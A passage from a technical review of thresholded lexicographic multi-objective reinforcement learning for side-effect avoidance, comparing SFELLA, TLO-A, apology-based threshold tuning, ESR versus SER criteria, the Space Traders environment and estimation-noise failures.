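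The other curves did less well overall. Exponential loss aversion uses $1 - e^{-x}$ for gains as well as losses, so no gain can be worth more than 1, and task values of 5 and 40 count almost the same. It beat TLO-A during training in Breakable Bottles but fell well behind in the other three tasks. In a separate test, an agent had to balance food, water and gold, and the experimenters raised the reward for gold sixteenfold. SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold square, while an equivalent of exponential loss aversion spent 40. The squaring rule scored almost the same as the plain sum, as expected, since most damage has a value of −1, which the rule leaves unchanged.

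### Where to apply the curve

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to each reward as it arrived, instead of to the estimated totals. SFELLA's advantage over TLO-A in Breakable Bottles disappeared, and in Doors it now performed much worse than TLO-A. They attribute the difference to learning speed and argue that both versions lead to the same result in the long run.

That argument holds only when there is a single reward to transform, and these episodes have many. Suppose an agent receives 1 point on each of five steps. Transforming each reward and then adding gives a total of −8.6, while adding first and then transforming gives −147. The agent is therefore solving a different problem in each version, however long it trains.

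Transforming each reward also removes the curve's benefit. A wasted step and a broken bottle each have a reward of −1, which becomes −1.7, so their relative weight is the same as in the plain sum. In Doors, the curve breaks the cancellation that the potential-based reward relies on. The reward for opening a door becomes −1.7 and the reward for closing it becomes only +0.7, so opening and then closing a door leaves a net penalty of 1.

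A third experiment tested whether SFELLA learned faster because it was smooth. Before applying the curve, the agent rounded its estimates to steps of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. If smoothness was the reason, coarser steps should lower its performance towards TLO-A's. In Breakable Bottles, with rounding applied to the side-effect values, the average training score was 6.6 for steps of 0.01, 4.1 for steps of 1, and 1.4 for steps of 100, compared with 1.8 for TLO-A.

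The scores fell as predicted, but the coarsest steps make the curve jagged and also remove information the agent needs. Rounded to the nearest 100, every side-effect value in this task is 0, so the agent ignores broken bottles. Rounding task values to the nearest 100 also removes the reward for deliveries, and the score dropped to −40. The drop from 6.6 to 4.1 is therefore better evidence for Smith and colleagues' explanation than the collapse at 100. They note that they varied the size of the steps but not their position, whereas TLO-A has one step in a well-chosen place. In Unbreakable Bottles, rounding the side-effect values helped slightly, presumably because an agent loses little by ignoring bottles it can pick up again.

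### Why the agent stops moving

TLO-A's training score in Breakable Bottles was low because, in some of the 100 repetitions, the agent was getting stuck with two bottles in its hands between about episodes 2,000 and 4,000. Its task performance in those repetitions stopped improving at the start of that period and caught up with SFELLA's only at the end.

Suppose the threshold is −0.2. Early in training, the agent takes many random actions, and one of them picks up a second bottle, which it cannot put down. If it sets off, it has a 27% chance of breaking a bottle, so the side-effect estimate is about −0.27, below the threshold. If it stays at the supply and pushes against the end of the row, the estimate is 0. TLO-A therefore chooses to stay, even though the agent loses another point with each action there. The episode ends only when the agent has delivered two bottles, so it stays until a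 random action moves it away from the supply.

The problem fades as the agent explores less, because it no longer picks up the second bottle by accident. This explains how TLO-A can do so poorly during training and still reach the best score afterwards. But the problem would return if someone handed the trained agent a second bottle.

Stopping lowers an agent's expected hidden score. An agent that sets off with two bottles can expect a total of about 28, even allowing for breakages, while one that stands still loses a point per step and earns nothing. TLO-A's waiting didn't make training safer either, since SFELLA kept working and did slightly less damage.

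If the bottles held acid and a person could come and take one, the verdict would change, because an agent that refused to move would be doing what its designer wanted. Smith and colleagues consider TLO-A's behaviour probably optimal where a minimum level of safety is required and the task is optional. They prefer SFELLA where it also matters that the agent learns quickly. They suggest that a stuck agent should ask a person for help when the non-linear rule excludes an action the agent would have chosen under a plain sum and leaves no other workable plan. This would suit the bottle task well, because the agent only needs someone to take a bottle from it.

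Waiting is safe only if the side-effect objective covers the harm that waiting can do. A robot that stops in a doorway to protect a vase may be blocking a fire exit. A TLO agent will still stop there if the side-effect objective includes only the vase.

Noisy value estimates, like exploration, cause problems near a threshold. The 2021 work found that they interfere with non-linear action selection, and Ding and colleagues later confirmed that they harm stability and convergence.

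### Setting the threshold by apology

A designer who doesn't know which side effects a user minds could leave the thresholds adjustable. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023), in *AI apology*, built an agent that adjusts its own thresholds through a cycle they call Act-Assess-Apologise. After each action, the agent checks whether the user is upset and whether something it just did could be the reason. If so, it apologises with a templated message and changes a threshold to avoid doing the same thing again. Its Q-values stay fixed and only the rule for choosing among actions changes, so the agent doesn't have to relearn anything.

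The experiments tested thresholded lexicographic ordering in a grid modelled on a living room. The agent has to collect some rubbish and return home without leaving the table out of place or running over the cat's tail. Each side effect carries a 50-point penalty on its own objective, and the agent can cancel the table penalty by moving the table back. In both layouts tested, the agent has to cause at least one of the side effects to finish the task.

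Harland and colleagues used a version of TLO with thresholds on all three objectives. It compares the clipped values for the task, the table and the cat, in that order, and then the unclipped values in the same order. The designer can switch off a threshold by setting it so low that every outcome meets it. Each threshold can be on or off, which gives eight combinations, and the agent cycled through them during 4,000 training episodes. The researchers trained ten agents this way and tested each with simulated users who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither.

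When a user cared about one thing, the agent avoided it significantly more often after apologising. In the second layout, when the user cared about the cat, the agent left the cat alone, displaced the table and usually finished the job, though slowly, which was roughly what the user would have wanted. In the first layout, when the user cared about the table, the agent's task completion rate fell by 60 or 70 percentage points from five of the eight starting combinations. The agent had learned to protect the table mainly by not collecting the rubbish, in some cases by repeating a useless action until the episode ended after 1,000 steps.

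In each layout, a better policy would have spared the harder-to-avoid object and finished in 15 steps, but the agent never learned it in any trial. Harland and colleagues attribute this to exploration, which tends to stay near the first acceptable solution it finds. The task threshold may also have contributed. They set it at 35, exactly what a 15-step route earns, so a single wasted step during training would put the route below the threshold. Because the task came first in their ordering, the agent would then favour a faster route regardless of its effect on the table or the cat.

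They regard the refusal to work as desirable when a side effect would have serious consequences, because the agent recognises that it can't do the job safely and stops. That is reasonable when the objectives conflict. Here, though, a user who cared only about the table could have had a tidy room and an undisturbed table, and the agent stopped because it hadn't found the route that achieved both.

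The most awkward result came in the second layout, with a user who cared about both the table and the cat. In all 800 test episodes, the agent took the route that spared the table, ran over the cat's tail and apologised. By Harland and colleagues' measure, 99% of those apologies were accurate. The agent identified what it had done wrong, but it had learned no policy that would satisfy this user, and its ordering still ranked the table above the cat.

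These conditions favoured the method. The agent could observe the simulated user's mood perfectly, and the user never became upset for reasons unrelated to the agent. Training covered every combination of thresholds, which is manageable for three objectives but would mean 1,024 combinations for ten. All the environments were also small. The bottle tasks have 240 states by the 2021 paper's count, so with three actions a table of 720 numbers holds every estimate for one objective. The Farama Foundation counts 360 only because it includes states in which the agent has already finished. An agent in a real living room would need a neural network to estimate its values, and its designers would have to set the thresholds without first working out the best route by hand.

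## Why random events defeat step-by-step choice

In Breakable Bottles, an agent that carries two bottles at once breaks one in about 27% of episodes. Its side-effect total is −1 in those episodes and 0 in the others, so the average is about −0.27. With a threshold of −0.5, the average is within the limit, but more than a quarter of the episodes violate it. The designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each episode or to the average, and Q-learning works much better with a limit on each episode.

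### Each episode or the average

Ding and colleagues define the two criteria with a utility function $u$. The expected scalarised return (ESR), which Peng and colleagues set out to maximise, applies $u$ to each episode's total and then takes the average:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{ESR}} = E_{\pi}\left[\,u\left(\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_k\right)\right]$$

The scalarised expected return (SER) takes the average first and then applies $u$ to it:

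$$V^{\pi}_{\text{SER}} = u\left(E_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_k\right]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_k$ is the reward vector on step $k$. Vamplew and colleagues swap the names of the two formulas, but their descriptions in words match the naming used here.

Suppose $u$ equals the task total when the side-effect total reaches the threshold, and minus infinity when it doesn't. Under ESR, even a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the threshold gives a policy a value of minus infinity, so the agent has to reach the threshold in every episode. Under SER, only the average has to reach it. If every policy carries some risk, this strict version of ESR can't rank them, because they all score minus infinity. The designer would need a finite penalty instead, and the agent would accept some chance of falling below the threshold in return for a large enough gain on the task.

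The two criteria can disagree when a non-linear rule such as TLO is used in an environment with random events. If nothing is random, every episode is the same as the average, so the criteria agree. They also agree for weighted sums, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

Ding and colleagues use medical treatment as an example of when ESR fits, since each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average patient's. Vamplew and colleagues use a factory with a large warehouse as an example for SER, because one day's poor output doesn't matter if the daily average is high enough. For side effects, a museum would want a limit on every episode, while a hotel that budgets for broken glasses could accept a limit on the average. A limit on a probability also belongs under SER, because if a day scores 1 when nothing breaks and 0 otherwise, the chance of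 an undamaged day is the average score.

### A lucky or unlucky start

Vamplew and colleagues show with a two-step example that the criteria can require different behaviour. The first step gives a reward of (1, 0) or (3, 0) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The agent then chooses one of five actions, A to E, which give progressively more reward on the first objective and less on the second. Action C gives (2.5, 6). The threshold on the first objective is 4.4.

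To meet the threshold in every episode, the agent has to choose its action based on the random reward it has received. After a reward of 1, only E brings the total to at least 4.4. After a reward of 3, every action does, so the agent can take A, which is best on the second objective. The agent can meet the threshold on average by always taking C. The total on the first objective is then 3.5 in half of the episodes and 5.5 in the other half.

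| Policy | Average outcome | Meets 4.4 in every episode | Meets 4.4 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E after a 1, A after a 3 | (4.6, 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Always C | (4.5, 6) | No | Yes |
| A or D by coin toss | (4.4, 7.5) | No | Yes |

The coin toss does best under SER if the designer allows stochastic policies. Among deterministic policies, always taking C is best under SER, and the policy that responds to luck is best under ESR.

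The two agents also need different running totals. An ESR agent adds up the rewards it has actually received, as in Deep Sea Treasure. If an SER agent did the same, it would compensate for bad luck that the average already allows for. Vamplew and colleagues' SER agent therefore estimates the average immediate reward of each action and adds up those estimates. After the first step its running total is always (2, 0), so C appears to give 4.5 on the first objective and the agent chooses it.

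Each version ran 20 times, with 1,000 training episodes per run. The agents that tracked actual rewards learned to choose according to the random first reward they had received, and those that tracked expected rewards learned to take C in 19 of the 20 runs. In the remaining run, the first reward had averaged only 1.891 during training. That put C's apparent total at 4.391, just below the threshold, so the agent took D.

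Vamplew and Foale point out that an SER agent that loses access to its rewards after training can carry on with the expected rewards it has already learned, but an ESR agent may not be able to, even with a good model for predicting rewards. In their example, the utility is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and on the second step the agent can collect 4 points on either objective. If it knows which reward it received, it can collect the missing 4 and score 4 every time. If it has only a model that predicts the average, (2, 2), it can't tell which objective is short, so it guesses wrong half the time and averages 2. Another route always gives (3, 3), which scores 3. An agent trained with the predicted rewards from the start would learn to take this route, but one trained with the real rewards would not.

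### Space Traders

In the two-step example, only the rewards are random. When the agent's actions also lead to random states, tracking expected rewards is no longer enough. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) introduced a small environment, Space Traders, to show this. A trader flies from its home planet, A, to planet B with a shipment, then returns with the payment. The first objective is 1 if the trader gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The second subtracts the time taken.

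There are three routes in each direction. The direct route is fairly short, but pirates may stop the ship. The indirect route is slow and safe. Teleporting takes no time but fails more often than the direct route. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

| From | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1 | (0, −12) | – | (0, −12) |
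| A | Direct | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 1 | (1, −10) | – | (1, −10) |
| B | Direct | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

The trader aims to spend as little time as possible while completing at least 88% of its missions. The 88% requirement is a limit on an average, so SER is the appropriate criterion. If every mission had to succeed, the trader would have to take the indirect route both ways.

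With three routes out and three back, there are nine deterministic policies.

| Route out | Route back | Average outcome | Meets 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | (1, −22) | Yes |
| Indirect | Direct | (0.9, −19.9) | Yes |
| Indirect | Teleport | (0.85, −12) | No |
| Direct | Indirect | (0.9, −14.5) | Yes |
| Direct | Direct | (0.81, −12.61) | No |
| Direct | Teleport | (0.765, −5.5) | No |
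| Teleport | Indirect | (0.85, −8.5) | No |
| Teleport | Direct | (0.765, −6.715) | No |
| Teleport | Teleport | (0.7225, 0) | No |

Three policies meet the threshold, and the fastest of them flies out directly and returns indirectly. TLO would select it if the agent compared whole policies. (No weighted sum would, because it lies in a concave region.)

A Q-learning agent chooses one leg at a time. At B, its success estimates are 1 for Indirect, 0.9 for Direct and 0.85 for Teleport. Only Direct and Indirect meet the threshold, and the agent takes Direct because it is faster. Its running total doesn't change this choice, because the only success reward comes at the end of the mission. At B, the total on the first objective is therefore 0 however the agent got there, whether it adds up actual or expected rewards.

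The agent at A can then compare only policies that return by the direct route. Their values are (0.9, −19.9) for Indirect, (0.81, −12.61) for Direct and (0.765, −6.715) for Teleport. Only Indirect meets the threshold, so the agent flies out indirectly and returns directly. This policy is not Pareto-optimal, because the reverse order, with a value of (0.9, −14.5), succeeds just as often and takes 5.4 fewer units of time on average. Part of that gap arises because missions that fail on the way out end early, but the reverse order is also faster when the mission succeeds, taking 16 units instead of 20.

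More training doesn't correct the mistake. Ding and colleagues ran the agent 20 times for 20,000 episodes, with a learning rate that fell gradually to zero so that the estimates could settle. In all 20 runs, the agent ended up taking the indirect route out and the direct route back.

### The same mistake with breakages

Suppose the traveller is a household robot that carries a tray to the far end of the house and comes back. It succeeds if it returns without breaking anything, and the owner wants this on at least 88% of days. If something breaks, the robot stops work for the day. In each direction, it can take a slow route with no risk, a quick route past a shelf of glasses with a 10% risk of a breakage, or an even quicker route with a 15% risk. The rewards are the same as in Space Traders.

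This robot goes out slowly and comes back past the glasses. It breaks something on 10% of days, which the owner accepts, but it wastes time. The same reasoning can also make it exceed the limit. Suppose a cupboard blocks the slow route out. At the far end of the house, the quick route back still has a 90% chance of breaking nothing, so the robot still plans to take it. Its best option at the start is then to go out quickly too, which leaves everything intact on only 81% of days. It therefore breaks something on 19% of days, although the owner allowed only 12%. Going out quickly and returning slowly would have kept breakages to 10% of days.

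A potential-based reward doesn't solve this on its own. It lets the robot read its running total from the state of the house, but that total reflects only what actually happened that day. A robot that reaches the far end without an accident has a total of 0, whichever route it took.

### What the agent would need to know

The 90% estimate for the quick route back is correct for a robot at the far end of the house, but it leaves out the days on which the robot never got there. If the robot goes out quickly, there is an accident on 10% of days before it reaches the far end. Those days use up most of the owner's allowance, so the robot should come back slowly. If it goes out slowly, none of the allowance has been used and it can come back quickly.

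Planning researchers had already analysed this problem in 2007. *Model-Lite Planning*, by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, gives an example in which a first action costs 1 and leads at random to one of two branches. In the first branch, which has a probability of 0.2, the agent can choose plan 1, which costs 50 and always succeeds, or plan 2, which costs 10 and succeeds half the time. In the second, which has a probability of 0.8, it can choose plan 3, which costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time, or plan 4, which costs nothing and never succeeds.

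| First branch | Second branch | Average cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Plan 3 | 35 | 0.8 |
| Plan 2 | Plan 3 | 27 | 0.7 |
| Plan 1 | Plan 4 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Plan 2 | Plan 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

Vamplew and colleagues add a threshold by requiring the agent to succeed at least 60% of the time while minimising cost. An agent that applies the threshold separately in each branch chooses plans 1 and 3, at a cost of 35. The best choice is plans 2 and 3, which cost 27 and succeed 70% of the time overall. Plan 2 succeeds less than 60% of the time on its own, but the agent rarely needs it, and plan 3 succeeds often enough to keep the overall rate above the threshold.

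If the probabilities of the two branches were swapped, plans 2 and 3 together would succeed only 55% of the time, and plan 2 would be the wrong choice. Yet the costs and success rates in the first branch would be the same, as would everything the agent had experienced on the way there. The right choice in one branch therefore depends on how often the agent ends up in the other and on what it does there.

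Q-learning relies on local decision-making, in which the agent picks each action using only information about the current state. A running total adds information about the earlier part of the episode, which is all the agent needs to enforce a limit on each episode. To enforce a limit on the average across episodes, the agent also needs information about episodes that went differently.

Changing one decision at a time doesn't help the trader either. Its learned policy is Indirect out and Direct back. Switching only the outward route to Direct lowers the success rate to 81%, and switching only the return route to Indirect makes the mission slower. The trader has to change both decisions together to reach the better policy.

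Bryce and colleagues avoid the problem by delaying the choice. Their planner keeps every undominated option at each state instead of a single best one. In Space Traders, it would keep all three routes back from B, combine each with each route out, and compare the complete policies at A. The planner must know the probabilities in advance, and the number of options it keeps can grow exponentially. Bryce and colleagues reduce that number by dropping options that are only slightly better than others. *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2023) later cited their call for heuristic search, which uses estimates of the remaining cost to explore only a small fraction of the states.

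A learning agent could keep several options per state too, but Vamplew and colleagues see two obstacles. After a random event, the agent has to know which stored option continues the policy it chose at the start, and existing algorithms don't always provide a way to tell. Standard neural networks also don't suit the task, because the number of options varies from state to state.

### Three repairs and where they fail

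Ding and colleagues tried three fixes that would keep Q-learning's basic method. They tested them on Space Traders and slightly altered versions of it, using 20 runs each and a decaying learning rate. The table shows how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy. A dash marks combinations for which they reported no result.

| Method | Space Traders | One added state | Travel times swapped |
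|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 0 | – | – |
| Redesigned rewards | 20 | 0 | – |
| Global statistics | 20 | – | 0 |
| Whole policies | 20 | 20 | 19 |

In the first repair, the agent loses 1 point on the success objective whenever a mission fails. Success totals now run from −1 to 1, so the threshold becomes $0.88 \times 1 + 0.12 \times (-1) = 0.76$. The direct route out has an average immediate reward of −0.1 on this objective, which the agent includes in its expected running total. At B, the direct route back has an estimate of 0.8. Adding the −0.1 gives 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the agent takes the indirect route back. If it had flown out indirectly, the running total would be 0 and the direct route back would be acceptable. The agent can therefore distinguish the two cases, and it learned the right policy in all 20 runs.

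The sums it compares are still not true averages. For the best policy, the agent at B adds −0.1 and 1 to get 0.9, but the policy's true average is 0.8, because 10% of missions never reach B. The error happened not to matter with these numbers.

Ding and colleagues then added one state, which delays the failure and its penalty by one step after a direct departure. Missions that reach B therefore have an expected running total of 0 again, and all 20 runs returned to the old mistake. For a low-impact agent, this would correspond to damage that appears some time after the action that caused it, such as when a robot nudges a vase towards the edge of a shelf and the vase falls an hour later. A designer might find a better reward for any particular environment, but would first have to understand how that environment works.

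The second repair gives the agent statistics about all its episodes. Multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning (MOSS) estimates how often the agent visits each state and what it earns in episodes that never include that state. It then ranks actions by

$$U(s,a) = p(s)\,\big[P(s) + Q(s,a)\big] + \big(1-p(s)\big)\,E_{\text{not } s}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the estimated share of episodes that visit state $s$, $P(s)$ is the average running total on arrival, and $E_{\text{not } s}$ is the average total in episodes that don't visit $s$. If the trader always flies out directly, it reaches B in 90% of missions, and the other 10% score 0 on success. The direct route back then has a success value of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81$, so the agent correctly rejects it. MOSS found the best policy in all 20 runs.

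As a further test, Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs. After the swap, the best policy is to fly out indirectly and return directly, with an average outcome of (0.9, −15.5). MOSS still chose the opposite order, which averages (0.9, −18.7), in every run. They trace this to exploration. An agent that always flies out indirectly should reach B every time, but during training it sometimes tries the riskier routes and fails, so its estimate of $p(s)$ for B is below 1. Once that estimate drops below about 0.978, the direct route back appears to miss the threshold of 0.88, because 0.978 times 0.9 is about 0.88.

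By the earlier reasoning, the unmodified agent would settle on the right order in this variant, because it prefers Indirect out and Direct back in both versions. MOSS prefers the reverse in both, so its perfect score on the original task is weak evidence that it had solved the general problem.

Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, also tried learning in one phase and gathering statistics in another, using only the agent's current best policy for the statistics, but this didn't solve the problem either. Even perfect statistics could leave an agent stuck, because they describe its current policy. Based on them, returning indirectly looks better if the agent currently flies out directly, and returning directly looks better if it flies out indirectly. In both versions of the task, each order therefore looks right to an agent that already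 follows it.

In the third repair, the agent chooses one of the nine policies at the start of each mission and follows it to the end, instead of deciding at each step. Over many missions, it learns the average outcome of each policy and applies TLO to those averages. The agent found the best policy in 59 of 60 runs across the three environments. The ordering rule and the threshold were unchanged, so this result is good evidence that the failures came from choosing one step at a time.

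Listing every deterministic policy is infeasible for environments much larger than Space Traders, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Space Traders has $3^2 = 9$, but the bottle tasks have $3^{240}$, a number with 115 digits. Ding and colleagues suggest that an agent might commit to a plan only across the random parts of an environment and reconsider in states where its actions have predictable results. This could keep the number of plans manageable when few events are random. Policy-gradient methods avoid the list by gradually adjusting one policy as a whole.

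### Remembering the route

K-learning, which Vincent published in 2024, stays closer to ordinary Q-learning. It learns a second set of estimates, called K-values, alongside the Q-values, and keeps both for each trajectory (the whole sequence of events so far) instead of each state. In Space Traders, the agent could therefore return from B differently depending on whether it arrived by the direct or indirect route. According to Ding and colleagues, K-learning finds the best policy for an average threshold in most runs on Vamplew and colleagues' environments.

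When K-learning stores its estimates in a table, the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten decisions with three options each allow 59,049 sequences of actions, before counting the possible outcomes of random events. A running total saves memory by treating many histories as the same, but K-learning gives up that saving.

### Mixing policies

If the designer allows random choices between policies, there is a much cheaper solution. Vamplew and colleagues consider a trader that picks one of two policies at the start of each mission. With probability 0.65 it teleports out and returns indirectly, and with probability 0.35 it takes the indirect route both ways. The average outcome is

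$$0.65 \times (0.85, -8.5) + 0.35 \times (1, -22) = (0.9025, -13.225)$$

This beats the best deterministic policy, at (0.9, −14.5), on both objectives. An 80–20 mixture would reach the threshold of 0.88 exactly and take 11.2 units of time. Both policies in the mixture are also easy to learn. Each can be optimal for a weighted sum of the objectives, so ordinary Q-learning can find them without the difficulties that a threshold causes.

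Vamplew and colleagues object that policies whose results vary so widely may be unsuitable when people want consistency, as the owner of the cluttered room did. The objection is weaker in Space Traders because each mission either succeeds or fails. A trader that chooses at random and one that follows the best deterministic policy both lose just under 10% of their missions, so over a year their owners would see almost the same pattern of losses. Choosing at random mainly makes travel times less regular, since some successful missions take 10 units and others take 22.

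An agent can also choose between policies based on its past results. In a version that Vamplew and colleagues describe for Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine makes the long trip to the largest treasure if its average treasure so far is below the threshold, and the shortest trip otherwise. Applied to side effects, the same method would let a robot with a clean record work carelessly until its average fell back to the limit. This would satisfy SER, but the earlier careful days would not help people near the robot on a careless day.

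As a compromise, Vamplew and colleagues propose maximising SER while limiting how much outcomes vary between episodes. Their example is a fishing company that cares about its average catch but has trouble storing very large catches and disappoints customers after small ones. In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent with similar preferences might alternate between treasures worth 3 and 50 instead of 1 and 124, and accept a lower average. Allowing only deterministic policies is one simple way to limit the variation, but it brings back the problem that Q-learning failed to solve in Space Traders.

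## Small estimation errors near the threshold

In Space Traders, the direct route back from planet B succeeds 90% of the time and teleporting succeeds 85% of the time. A Q-learning agent must estimate these rates from experience, and TLO is unusually sensitive to errors in these estimates. With a threshold of 88%, an error of just over three percentage points can put either option on the wrong side of the threshold.

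With a single reward, a small estimation error can lead to only a small loss. Suppose an agent overestimates the value of the worse of two actions by 0.5. It will choose that action only if the other is better by 0.5 or less, so it loses at most 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the total in a weighted sum.

Ding and colleagues show how a threshold can turn a small estimation error into a large loss, using two actions with values (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second value if the first reaches 8.8, and the second value minus 100 if it doesn't. (The published example gives the threshold as 0.88, which both actions would meet, but the calculations fit 8.8.) The true utilities are 5 and −94. If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, the second action appears to have a utility of 6, so the agent chooses it and loses 99 points. A plain sum would score the actions 15 and 14.5, so the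 agent could lose at most 0.5 points from the same error. If the second action's first value were 8.79, an error of 0.01 would cause the same 99-point loss.

Most of that loss comes from the 100-point penalty, so the loss is realistic only if missing the threshold is that bad. An error of 0.01 cannot make the agent accept an action that misses the threshold by more than 0.01, and an owner who allows five fallen objects will hardly notice an average of 5.01. Such a small miss matters much more if harm jumps at the threshold, as it does at the temperature where a cloth catches fire.

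Errors in the other direction can greatly reduce task performance even when harm grows gradually. In the cluttered room, Careful has a value of (−5, 4), so it exactly meets a threshold of −5. If the robot estimates its side-effect value as −5.01, it chooses Idle and delivers nothing. When the threshold is set exactly at the intended policy's side-effect value and errors are equally likely in both directions, the robot will reject that policy about half the time.

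### Twenty runs, four different policies

Vamplew and colleagues trained their Space Traders agent with a constant learning rate of 0.01, so each result moves an estimate 1% of the way towards 1 after a success or 0 after a failure. Three failures in a row take the estimate for the direct route back from 0.9 to about 0.873, below the threshold. The estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which is as large as the distance between the true value and the threshold.

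Of the 20 runs, 12 ended with the indirect route out and the direct route back, the policy that step-by-step choice should produce. Four ended with the indirect route both ways, two with the indirect route out and teleporting back, and one with the best policy, the direct route out and the indirect route back. Vamplew and colleagues attribute the one success to chance. These counts add up to 19, not 20.

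Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 13, 4, 2 and 1. Steadily lowering the learning rate to zero removed this variation, but all 20 runs then ended with the same wrong policy, which took the indirect route out and the direct route back.

They made the same comparison for their three repairs on the original task. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy and how many ended with a policy that succeeds less than 88% of the time.

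| Agent | Best policy, constant rate | Below threshold, constant rate | Best policy, decaying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Global statistics | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Whole policies | 14 | 3 | 20 |

The agent in the last row makes no step-by-step choices, so its results isolate the effect of noise. It still ended with the wrong policy in six constant-rate runs. In one run, a few lucky missions twice made taking the direct route both ways look best, although that policy succeeds only 81% of the time. Across the four agents, 14 of the 80 constant-rate runs ended with a policy that misses the threshold.

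### Mistakes that the agent never corrects

An agent can correct an estimate that is too high by acting on it. In one run that Vamplew and colleagues examined, teleporting back briefly appeared to meet the threshold after about 8,500 episodes and again after about 9,500. The agent began teleporting, experienced its true failure rate and stopped.

An estimate that is too low can last much longer. From about episode 12,000, the same agent strongly favoured the direct route back. Around episode 13,500, its estimate for that route fell below the threshold, so it switched to the indirect route. By then it was taking very few random actions, and it tried the direct route back too rarely for the estimate to recover. The switch should have made the direct route out attractive, but the agent was also trying that route too rarely to learn this. It finished with the slowest policy, taking the indirect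 route both ways.

This asymmetry makes a trained agent too cautious about side effects, which is better than not being cautious enough. But correcting an estimate that is too high causes damage, since a robot learns by breaking glasses that a route past them is riskier than it seemed. If training stops before the robot corrects the estimate, it keeps taking the risky route.

### Averages that describe no real outcome

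*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, describes two further problems. The first, which they call value function interference, arises because a Q-value is an average over possible futures, and a non-linear rule can rank that average differently from the futures that went into it.

In their example, the utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. One action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 14 − 5 = 9. But the agent stores their average, (7, −3, −3), whose utility is 14 − 9 = 5. It therefore prefers another action that always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. This is the right choice under SER, which scores the average outcome, but the wrong one under ESR, which scores each episode. Across a range of settings, all but one of the trials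 with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong action under ESR. Only very high rates worked, because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome. A decaying rate would not help here, since the stored average is accurate.

Interference can also arise in a deterministic environment. In a second example, the first action leads to a state where the agent can choose either of the two outcomes with utility 9. If it breaks the tie at random, the estimate for the first action again drifts towards (7, −3, −3). Always breaking ties the same way reduced the share of trials with wrong results by almost 30 percentage points, but some settings still failed in most or all trials. The remaining failures seem to occur because the agent's estimate of which action is better changes as it learns.

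Under the full definition of TLO for two objectives, two different vectors never tie, so random tie-breaking is harmless. But noise near the threshold can still make the agent alternate between actions, as random tie-breaking would if they tied. If the estimate for Careful keeps crossing −5, the robot will alternate between Careful, at (−5, 4), and Idle, at (0, 0). An earlier action that leads to this choice may then get an estimate near (−2.5, 2), which neither policy would produce. Neural networks probably make this worse. Vamplew and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the preferred actions of deep Q-learning agents change extremely often during training.

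### Overestimates let harmful actions through

The second problem is sensitivity to overestimation. Q-learning tends to overestimate because its update uses the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5.

With a single reward, adding the same error to every action's estimated value leaves the actions' order unchanged. Under TLO, overestimating every value by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on the ten Pareto-optimal policies of a Deep Sea Treasure variant, using 1,000 randomly chosen settings each for weighted sums and TLO. Weighted sums made no mistakes when every estimate was too high by the same amount. TLO made many mistakes even when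 the errors were small, and almost all its choices were wrong when they were large. In one case, the time threshold was −13, and a policy with 18.5 points of treasure and a time value of −14 ranked eighth. Adding 2.5 to every value moved it to first place, although its true time value missed the threshold.

When the errors differed between policies, weighted sums also made mistakes, but fewer than TLO and with smaller losses. The experiment added errors to known values instead of training an agent, so it measures how sensitive each rule is to errors but not how large those errors would be in practice.

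Evidence from real training comes from research on constrained MDPs, which usually measures harm as a cost to keep below a limit. An underestimated cost therefore corresponds to an overestimated side-effect value. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 episodes for two established methods. Both methods consistently underestimated costs during training. Unsafe actions with high rewards then looked safe, and later updates carried the error back to earlier decisions.

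TLO's filter also tends to select actions whose estimated side-effect values are too high. Suppose the threshold is −5 and ten shortcuts each save time but have a true side-effect value of −5.5. If each estimate independently has a 10% chance of being at least 0.5 too high, there is a 65% chance that at least one shortcut passes. The robot will then prefer it to slower, acceptable routes. The more actions the robot can choose from, the more likely a harmful one is to pass by mistake.

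### What the remedies cost

A decaying learning rate reduces random error by averaging over more experience, and it needs more experience the closer an action is to the threshold. For the direct route back, about 2,000 tries bring the standard error down to a third of the 0.02 gap. If the gap were 0.002, the agent would need about 200,000. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent overestimate, and an agent whose learning rate has reached zero can't adjust if its surroundings change.

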